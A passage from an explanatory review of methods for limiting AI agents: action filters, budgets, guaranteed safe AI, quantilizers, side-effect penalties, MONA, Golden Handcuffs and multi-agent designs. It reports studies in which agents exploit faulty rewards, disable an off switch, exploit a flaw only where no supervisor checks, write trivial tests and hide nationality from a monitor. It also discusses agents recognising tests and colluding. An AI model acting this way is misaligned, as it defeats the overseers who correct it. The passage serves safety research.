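An agent can also learn workarounds during training, if its developers train it with the filter switched on. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this depends on the learning method. They add one component to the usual decision problem, a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Without a filter, P_A simply equals the policy's own probability for the action. With an action mask, it is zero for forbidden actions. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

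The four methods in the table all aim at the same best policy when there is no filter, but adding one leads them to different policies because they estimate future rewards differently.

| Learning method | What it assumes when it estimates future reward | How it responds to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best-scoring action will come next | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action its own policy proposes will come next | Ignores it |
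| Empirical Sarsa | The action that really happened, after filtering, will come next | Steers away from situations where the filter would reduce its reward |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; it varies whole policies and keeps those that earn most | Steers away from such situations, and also shapes its policy to get past the filter |

Langlois and Everitt tested these methods on a task that an agent could do in simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more in either setting. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

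Each method behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw, earning 1 point. Evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, earning 3 points. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that earned least, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is wrong.

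Ignoring interference has a disadvantage too, because a method that ignores a supervisor changing the agent's actions also ignores damage that changes them. In another small world, the agent could disable its off switch before a supervisor used it. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tended to leave the switch alone, while those trained with the other two methods disabled it. But when a bottle of whisky offered a small reward and made the agent's later moves erratic, the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it and the others avoided it.

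The proof that Q-learning ignores a filter requires every action to happen repeatedly in every state during training. Under a strict mask, the forbidden action never happens, so the proof doesn't cover the simplest kind of enforced limit. The experiments also used only tiny problems. Reinforcement learning for language models often scores a whole attempt by its result, which is closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning. Developers therefore shouldn't count on such agents to ignore a filter that was present in training. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. Switching the filter on only after training prevents agents from learning workarounds this way, but an agent that plans can still look for them during a task.

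### Limits on totals and effects

The obvious remedy for split payments is to limit the total. Suppose the utility normally pays a total of 60,000 a month to many suppliers.

| Limit | Two invoices of 6,000 from one contractor | Most the agent could pay out in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 per payment | Both pass | No maximum |
| 10,000 per supplier per month | The second fails | 10,000 times the number of suppliers |
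| 60,000 per month from the account | Both pass | 60,000 |
| Both monthly limits | The second fails | 60,000, with at most 10,000 to any one supplier |

The account budget allows both invoices, but it may be the most useful limit in the table because it caps what the utility can lose in a month, whatever plan the agent finds. Brooker's refund gateway does the same for refunds.

A designer can also set a budget for risk. In Nayebi's framework, the designer assigns each action a risk value, and the control meter rises by that value plus some random noise. A separate monitor could add up the risk values and halt the agent when the total reaches the budget. With a budget of 1% and a value of 0.01% for each change to the grid's software, the agent could make 100 changes before a person had to review its work. If no value understates the real risk, the total risk up to that point is at most 1%,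 regardless of the order in which the agent acts. Each new budget allows up to another 1% of risk.

Other limits could apply to an action's effects. Nayebi's caution goal averages how much an action changes the expected score on each of several side goals, such as keeping the off switch working or preserving the power supply. It compares the action with doing nothing from the present situation. A limit of 0.01 per action on this measure would have the same flaw as the payment cap, because 50 actions in the same direction could add up to a change of 0.5. Measuring from the start of the task would catch this, but it would also count changes that other people made in the meantime.

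A limit on totals works best where every route to the harm passes through one point that somebody can measure. Money leaves through a bank account, and an overloaded electrical transformer gets hot whatever caused the overload. Such limits work less well for misleading advice, which has no comparable point of measurement.

Someone must also be able to see the total across all agents. Ten agents with a budget of 10,000 each can spend 100,000 together. A company can solve this for its own agents with a shared budget, but not for agents that belong to its suppliers and customers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. It warns that interactions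 between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### How much a limit has to specify

A list of forbidden actions looks much easier to write than a full objective. If an agent has 1,000 possible tool calls, marking each as allowed or forbidden takes one bit per call, or 125 bytes in total. The list is this short because it classifies each call on its own. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten calls, so classifying every sequence separately would take 10³⁰ bits. The short list allows any sequence of permitted calls, so it misses payments that are harmless individually but too large together.

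A rule about sequences can still be short if the bad result is simple to describe. For example, a shield can work out which sequences break the rule "The balance must never fall below zero." Designers also need less information if they forbid more than necessary. A ban on every action requires no knowledge of what people value, and it prevents the agent from causing a catastrophe if doing nothing is safe. The designers must then judge each useful action to be safe before they permit it. A limit therefore needs less information than a full objective mainly because its owner accepts some loss of useful work.

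For the same reason, Arbital recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. If the designers forget to list a permitted action, the agent is somewhat less useful, but if they forget to forbid a harmful one, the agent can take it. A list of permitted actions still doesn't prevent the agent from combining them in harmful ways.

This advantage disappears when the rule is simply to avoid harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so applying the rule requires a very detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law. Forbidding only advice the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

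Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for narrow properties. Level 7 would completely encode everything people might want in every context, so a limit at that level would amount to a full objective. They suggest starting with tasks that need only simple specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser's rule is manageable because it covers only named pathogens, whereas a rule against making anything dangerous would be much harder to specify.

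Dalrymple and colleagues require that an agent be able to satisfy even a demanding specification completely. Unlike an agent pursuing an ordinary reward, it then has nothing to gain by pushing further.

Even correct limits do not fix errors in the objective. Singha notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. The grid agent could leave every threshold unchanged and still improve this year's outage figures by postponing maintenance that next year's supply depends on.

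### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues call systems with three components "guaranteed safe AI". A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't. A shield is a small example of such a system. They also discuss self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and household robots. Their specification for the robots includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which raises the same difficulty as the chatbot.

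A safety proof based on a world model is only as reliable as the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 100,000, this bound falls to 37% over 100,000 steps. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety over a million steps would require ε of about one in 100 million.

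The agent's search also raises the risk that the verifier will approve a harmful plan. Suppose errors in the world model lead the verifier to approve one harmful plan for every 10,000 it checks. If the agent submits 5,000 plans, there is a 39% chance that at least one harmful plan passes, and the agent will choose it if its score favours such plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that an uncertain model yields a weak guarantee. The model can list a range of possible human behaviour rather than predict exactly what people will do, and the proof must then hold for the whole range. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. These replies are good, but the authors are less convincing when they argue that any AI able to carry out complicated dangerous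 plans would show that accurate enough world models are possible. Such an AI might hold its model in a form that nobody could check. It would also need to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to handle any plan the AI proposes.

Critics concentrate on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proofs need fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both. One commenter on it dismisses the idea of proving any non-trivial safety property but supports monitoring AI systems while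 they run. Another thinks much of the plan is too immature to help soon but would keep the part about securing software.

The largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has since moved in that direction. ARIA, a British government research agency, runs the programme, which Dalrymple designed. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving so quickly, and would expand its mathematical tools instead. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann puts the redirected funding at £18 million and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely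 than before.

The programme now begins with cybersecurity, where a program's code determines much more of what matters than any formula does for a household or a patient. Ammann cites an earlier American project that put verified components, including the core of an operating system, into real systems such as a crewed helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight further projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Some of this work is on containing AI agents, so it could strengthen the permission systems and sandboxes that other limits depend on.

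AI is making proofs much easier to produce, but this doesn't answer the critics' main objection. Ammann accepts that as proof-writing scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit. The plan also suggests measuring harm against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If a grid already has a 2% yearly chance of a blackout, a rule could require the agent to keep the chance below 2.1%. The agent could then act even though every option carries some risk, but someone would have to estimate the 2% correctly.

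### What a checker can decide

Nayebi proves that no computer program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever cause a breach (Proposition 4, November 2025 version). The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. For any program, Nayebi constructs an agent that stays idle while the program runs and commits a breach if the program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe would also solve the halting problem.

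The result still holds under stronger oversight. Nayebi extends it to agents that can consult the oversight method, and the methods covered include well-known proposals such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. Developers then have three options, which they can combine: allow only agents simple enough to check, accept guarantees that hold only with some probability, or rely on detecting and responding to problems. Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to simple agents and chooses the other two options.

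This result applies only partly to enforced limits, because a filter doesn't always have to predict what an agent will do. If the breach is a write to the threshold settings, running Nayebi's constructed agent from an account without write access makes it harmless, whether or not its program ever stops. Prediction becomes necessary when the harm depends on what follows a permitted action. If the agent starts a process on another company's computer, no general method can determine whether that process will ever do damage. The filter must then block some harmless requests or let some dangerous ones through.

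According to Proposition 5, a randomised program can check in a reasonable time whether the chance of a breach within a fixed number of steps is zero, without revealing private data. As worded, the claim is too strong. An agent might draw 100 random bits and commit a breach only if they match one hidden pattern. It would breach about once in 10³⁰ runs, so no realistic number of trials would find the pattern. A fast method that could always distinguish such an agent from a safe one would also solve NP-complete problems, a huge class for which nobody has a fast method.

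Testing can support a more modest claim. If about 3,000 independent trial runs produce no breach, a tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a breach per run is below 0.1%. With 10,000 steps per run, this requires about 30 million steps of testing. The result applies only to agents that behave in use as they did in the trials, and only up to the number of steps tested in each run.

### Rules and norms

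The payment cap failed because it was a rule standing in for a broader principle, that nobody should commit the utility to large spending without agreement. A good employee who had to sign a long lease with small monthly payments would see that this principle applied, even if no rule mentioned leases. Sarma takes this contrast between rules and norms from the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Ludwig Wittgenstein. "Do not output X" is a rule, while "do not assert anything without enough evidence" is a norm. Sarma concludes that no finite list of rules can approximate a norm.

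In a narrow job, such as handling a shop's refunds, a few rules can match the shop's intentions in nearly every case that comes up. The gap between rules and intentions matters more for an agent with a broad job and a long horizon. If one action in 1,000 falls outside what the rule-writers had in mind, an agent that takes 10,000 actions will face about ten such cases.

A system can handle unforeseen cases by refusing them, asking another AI model to apply the norm, or asking a person. Refusing makes the agent less useful. Another model can judge a lease that no rule mentions, but it is harder to verify than a short rule. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2, below handwritten rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases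 where agents exceeded their authority after receiving deliberately ambiguous instructions.

### Blocked work and hasty approvals

When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 20 harmless actions for every harmful one. Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted. With a 2% chance of a mistaken block at each step, only 13% of 100-step tasks would finish without an interruption.

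If a person reviews each blocked action, about 95% of the requests they see will be harmless, and they may learn to approve without looking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review, with 21% saying this about reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% about using the internet or outside tools.

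Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely, so the checks may be weakest where agents have the most freedom. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than the rest did.

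Knowing about the risks didn't lead developers to review actions more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

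The survey did not use a representative sample, and it relied on self-reports. It didn't measure how many harmful requests people approved, or whether they did so because they were tired. Approving a routine request quickly can also be sensible. But 63% of the developers rated at least half of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, so it is risky to assume that a person will catch whatever the rules miss. Sarma predicts a related decline, in which professionals who must verify AI outputs under pressure to meet targets end up checking boxes instead of using their judgment.

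Some ways of reviewing seem to work better. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to let through four of the more dangerous types of action, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents' actions should have clear bounds, be easy to observe or be reversible.

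Limits of that kind could also reduce the number of requests a person has to review. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests take 100 minutes a day. If fixed rules settled all but the ten that were both risky and impossible to undo, careful review would take five minutes. Somebody would still have to sort the actions correctly, and a payment that the bank can reverse today may be impossible to recover next week.

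## Limiting how hard or how far ahead an agent optimises

An agent that searches less hard for gains makes fewer harmful requests for reviewers to catch. Designers can make the agent settle for a good plan instead of the best one, or train it to look only a short way ahead. Neither change requires correcting the objective or lengthening the list of forbidden actions. Both make the agent less capable, and it is hard to remove the dangerous abilities while keeping the useful ones.

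### A moderate amount of optimisation

Marklund and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 puts a minimum on the information in a safe objective, also prove that a poor objective can be useful in moderation. They call this result, Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a base policy, an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then decides how likely to make each policy, so as to maximise

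λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the base policy)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Theorem 1, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows the base policy. As λ grows, the agent comes closer to optimising the proxy at full strength.

Suppose the designer can supply only a few bits of information about the true objective. Theorem 3 proves that some proxy within that limit, used at some pressure above zero, gives better expected results than the base policy. The only condition is that some policies in the base sometimes turn out better than others. By Theorem 1, optimising at full strength with so few bits would lead to catastrophe, so a moderate pressure beats both extremes. Only the comparison with full strength depends on Theorem 1's assumptions.

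The formula multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(λ × proxy score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the utility's engineers are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. Five hundred prevent an outage, with a proxy score and a true value of 1. Another 499 achieve nothing and score 0 on both. The last edits the simulator, so its proxy score is 3 but its true value is −10. A plan picked at random is worth 0.49 on average. At λ = 1 the average rises to 0.62. At λ = 2 it falls to −0.07, because the agent now edits the simulator 9% of the time. At λ = 5 the agent edits the simulator 98% of the time.

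Developers already use two rough versions of this idea. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for drifting from the pretrained model or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment.

The theorem doesn't show where a company should stop optimising. It also applies only when the designer can choose both the proxy and the pressure, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a proxy the company already has. Heath (2026) recounts in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that Gao and colleagues observed the rise and fall in systems trained against a learned reward model. But they could see the peak because they had a gold-standard reward to measure it with, and a company that had such a reward would have little need for a proxy.

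Both versions limit the agent's ability by keeping it near what its base policy could already do, which Marklund and colleagues list as an open problem. Both versions belong with objective design because a high enough proxy score can still move the agent away from the base policy.

### Sampling from the best plans

At λ = 5, the agent is nearly 1,000 times more likely to edit the simulator than an engineer is to propose doing so. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer puts a fixed limit on this factor. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the method in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The agent starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

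The limit follows from the rescaling. When q is 1%, the top actions' combined probability rises from 1% to 100%, so each becomes at most 100 times as likely. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm also rises at most 100-fold. The table applies the rule to the engineers' 1,000 plans.

| Share of plans the agent samples from | Average proxy score | Chance of editing the simulator | Average true value |
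|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1.20 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 100% | −10 |

The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. But an engineer who watched only the proxy score would keep lowering q, because each lower value in the table gives a higher score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this, describing q as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

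A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from its base distribution. If engineers would cause a disaster once in a million plans, a 1% quantilizer could cause one in 10,000. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision rules, including a quantilizer that draws evenly from all outcomes and so isn't limited by human habits. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would rarely delegate its work to a full-strength optimiser, because people would find that bizarre. But software engineers launch optimisation programs every day, so it may not seem bizarre for a coding agent. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build its successors as quantilizers.

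Long horizons cause the most trouble. The hundredfold limit applies to one draw, so it holds for an agent that samples a complete 1,000-step plan once. An agent that samples from the top 1% of actions afresh at every step can make each action 100 times likelier. If a blackout takes three particular actions in a row, each of which engineers choose once in 1,000 times, the results differ enormously:

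| Who chooses | Highest chance of the three actions |
|---|---|
| Engineers | One in a billion |
| Quantilizer that samples whole plans | One in 10 million |
| Quantilizer that samples each step | One in 1,000 |

Harm that each action causes on its own adds up instead of multiplying. But to keep the total factor within 100 over 1,000 steps in the worst case, an agent that samples each step separately could discard only about the lowest-scoring 0.5% of actions each time, which is almost pure imitation. An agent that samples whole plans avoids this limit, but it needs a trustworthy base distribution over those plans and has to predict how each will turn out 1,000 steps later.

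The bound also covers only harms that the proxy overlooks, not benefits it overlooks. Suppose engineers often phone a hospital before working on its supply, and the proxy gives no credit for the call. A quantilizer may skip the call to save time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee fails if hidden benefits have no upper limit. If hidden losses have no limit either, only pure imitation still has a guarantee. *when to use quantilization* suggests that a fully general autonomous agent is in this position, because its actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

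Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a car earned reward for being far to the right, and an agent trained on that reward stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers built from human demonstrations did better than the reward-maximising agents in all three. They did substantially better than plain imitation at one setting in the robot task, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks. In theory, pinball should have suited them best, as the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

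*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a different guarantee, that a quantilizing agent's average loss approaches zero when the observed reward is false in very few states. The agent first acts at random until it has visited every state, which would make a system such as a power grid fail.

A quantilizer that draws on plans engineers propose can outdo the average engineer but can't use a plan that no engineer would propose. A filter that refused every plan outside this base distribution would be an enforced limit. Ranking plans within the distribution is still part of the agent's optimisation, so a harmful plan that engineers occasionally propose becomes more likely to be chosen when it scores well.

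### Penalising side effects

A designer can also leave the agent free to find the best plan but charge it for large effects on the world. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, the measure behind Nayebi's caution goal, for this purpose. The agent maximises

task reward − λ × (average change in the best score it could get on each side goal)

The penalty counts a rise in attainable scores as much as a fall, because an agent that can achieve far more on its side goals has gained power. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent could average 50 on its side goals. Repairing a line earns 5 points and raises the average to 51, for a net score of 4. Taking control of every substation earns 20 points but raises the average to 90, for a net score of −20.

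Because this is still a penalty, a takeover worth 50 points would go ahead. The measure also has loopholes besides letting many small steps add up. It tracks what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent could build a helper that gathers power for the main task and refuses every other request. Its time horizon is also only as long as that of the side goals. If they use a discount factor of 0.9, losing the backup supply 100 steps from now barely changes the penalty.

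Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that measures of this kind require observing the state of the world, which has limited their use to simple settings such as grid worlds. They also discourage useful changes. For example, a second supply line to a hospital would increase what the agent could achieve, so the measure would penalise the agent for building it.

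### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The grid agent edits its simulator because doing so will earn rewards later. If training ignored later rewards, it would not reinforce the edit, but it also wouldn't reinforce useful preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, try to keep the preparation. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent trains to maximise only

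immediate reward + the overseer's approval of this action

This amounts to a discount factor of 0. The overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. If the overseer sees no value in editing the simulator, the agent gets no approval for it, however much reward the edit would bring later.

The method is meant to prevent hacks that work only if the agent completes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever judges the current step.

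The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well while its code failed a better set of hidden tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on the hidden tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting rather artificial.

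In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from its own rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone without the monitor catching it. It described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it reached about the best score possible without knowing nationality.

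The third was a small grid world where an agent could block a camera and then score twice. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to learn to do so.

The result depends on how the overseer forms its approval. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its score as the approval, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turned out. Relying on that judgement also causes the loss of ability. AlphaGo's "Move 37" looked like a blunder to expert players, and an agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned it.

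The method does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, as GPT-5 did in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. In January 2025, they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first.

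Heath examined what happens when the overseer is a learned model. In the data released from the original experiment on the camera task, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of episodes and MONA with none, and the MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures aren't an independent replication. In Heath's own runs, the best agent with a learned overseer never hacked but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had barely learned the task and had little chance to learn the hack. The runs don't yet show whether a learned overseer is safe.

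MONA works entirely through training. It removes a reason to learn certain plans, but nothing stops a trained agent from carrying one out.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that plans ahead without restriction but is averse to anything new. The design starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and maximises its expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could go as low as −L, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, it believes it could gain at most 1 but lose L by trying something new.

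The agent expresses the value of its future as a discounted average, so a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1. It hands control to a mentor policy, which can be a person or a trusted AI system, in two situations:

- If the value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action, and the agent then checks again.
- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from what mentors do.

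A small suspicion is enough to trigger the safety handover. If the agent assigns probability p to every future reward being −L, the value of its future is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This bound falls to −1 when p is 2/(L + 1), or about 0.2% when L is 1,000.

The suspicion comes from the range of environments the agent considers. For any event E that has never happened, such as a write to the threshold settings, one of these environments matches everything the agent has seen, but its rewards drop to −L forever once E happens. No past observation can count against this environment, because it predicts all of them. Its weight depends on K(E), the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E.

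From this, Ebtekar and Cohen derive a safety guarantee, Corollary 6. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the optimising part of the agent never takes an action that triggers E until a mentor has done so. Nobody has to list E in advance. One value of L covers every event simple enough to satisfy the inequality, including breaches that the designers never thought of. This answers the main objection to lists of forbidden actions, at least in theory.

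It also makes L enormous. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L has to be about a million, and each additional bit doubles L. A program that recognises a loosened threshold in raw grid data could easily take 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes, and L would then be about 10³⁰¹.

The paper's other main result, Theorem 1, limits how much worse the agent does than its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of times it falls noticeably short grows more slowly than T, roughly as T^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero. But the bound on the squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). No squared shortfall can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until T is larger than this term. With L at 1,000, that takes about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent might learn much faster than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

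Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the share of time spent with mentors shrinks towards zero. This takes a very long time for a far-sighted agent, because the exploratory handovers last longer when γ is close to 1. The following shares come from their schedule and exclude the safety handovers.

| Steps so far | Share of time with mentors, γ = 0.9 | Share of time with mentors, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
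| 1 million | 19% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 78% |
| 1 trillion | 0.5% | 32% |

Under the current schedule, a human mentor would do nearly all of the far-sighted agent's work for its first million steps. A designer could choose a lighter schedule but would need a new proof.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. No computer can run the ideal agent, and a computable version that they cite is still very slow. They report no experiments. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never reach outcomes that would need more skill than any mentor has. The mentors must also be safe, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. If mentors do something harmful often enough, the agent stops treating it as new. For example, engineers who routinely adjust tests to make them pass would teach the agent that this is normal.

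Corollary 6 covers events that the agent's own action completes. A blackout, however, shows up in the readings afterwards, and the agent then guarantees an immediate handover to a mentor, who may be too late. The mentor also might not be able to stop a successor that the agent had already built without the handcuffs.

The agent's own estimate of its future reward determines when the handover happens, so the handover fails the test for an enforced limit, though it resembles one. It is still more robust than an ordinary penalty, because no gain can exceed 1 and because the agent plans as if it would never hand over, so it has no direct reason to prevent a handover.

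### Dividing the work among limited agents

All of these methods weaken a single agent. The position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with several agents, each with limits on its information, computing power, authority or available actions. On the grid, one component could plan repairs, another could check the plans, and a third could carry out approved work without being able to plan anything.

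Their safety argument is that serious harm usually requires several abilities at once. To leak secrets on a stranger's instructions, for example, an agent must read private data, read untrusted text and send messages. If no component can do all three, the leak has to pass through a connection between components, where software can inspect or block it. Hyland and colleagues extend this to long horizons, arguing that a component with few tools and a local goal can carry out fewer policies, so an error in its objective is less likely to grow into extreme behaviour.

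The separated abilities can recombine, however. A planner that directs the other components over 1,000 steps is again a long-horizon agent, using those components as tools. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that components might collude or hide forbidden information in permitted messages. They stress that a system can be unsafe even if every component is safe. Because no theorems yet establish when safe components make a safe system, they call modularity an engineering heuristic.

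A checker also helps less if it shares the planner's blind spots. Suppose 1% of plans are faulty and the checker misses 5% of faults. If its misses are independent of the planner's errors, 0.05% of all plans are faulty but still pass. If the checker and planner are both blind to half of the faults, about 0.5% of all plans are faulty but still pass.

This proposal is the closest of these to enforced limits, because restrictions on a component's permissions and connections can hold regardless of its objective. It reduces ability on tasks that are hard to divide. Hyland and colleagues leave the comparison with single-agent systems to future benchmarks.

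### Not building long-term planners

Michael Cohen, co-author of the Golden Handcuffs paper, has also argued for a far simpler limit. In a 2024 article in *Science*, which Osogami quotes, Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent that plans over long periods far more effectively than people could "take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity", and conclude that nobody should build a sufficiently capable one.

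Their case rests on the difficulty of testing an agent both safely and reliably. A test in the real world could cause the disaster. In an artificial environment, the agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is released. Making the environment more secure tends to make it less realistic, and so easier to recognise as a test.

This is a strong argument against certifying such agents by testing alone, but a weaker one against building them at all, because a shield's guarantee, for instance, doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in tests. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can model the world and isolate the limits well enough to constrain an agent that plans better than its designers do. Nobody has yet shown that they can do this for an agent with open-ended access to the world. The ban gives up everything useful that these agents might do, and it restricts developers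 instead of the agent.

A ban also needs a way to identify the agents it covers. Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific measure, the computing power used in training. Osogami objects that planning ability increasingly comes from computation done while the agent runs, and proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators could count actions even where they couldn't observe the state of the world. In the simplest version, they would permit runs of T steps once they knew that runs of T − 1 steps had a very low risk.

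It would take about 3 million runs without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per run. An agent could also save its plan, stop at the limit, get a hasty approval and carry on. Osogami similarly objects to limits on run-time computation because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next.

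## What language-model agents show about training and enforcement

Some language-model agents already act alone for far longer than a cautious limit on consecutive actions would allow. In a set of security exercises, Anthropic's Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human input. Developers use both training and enforced limits to keep such agents within bounds. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each published detailed accounts of agents that exceeded those bounds.

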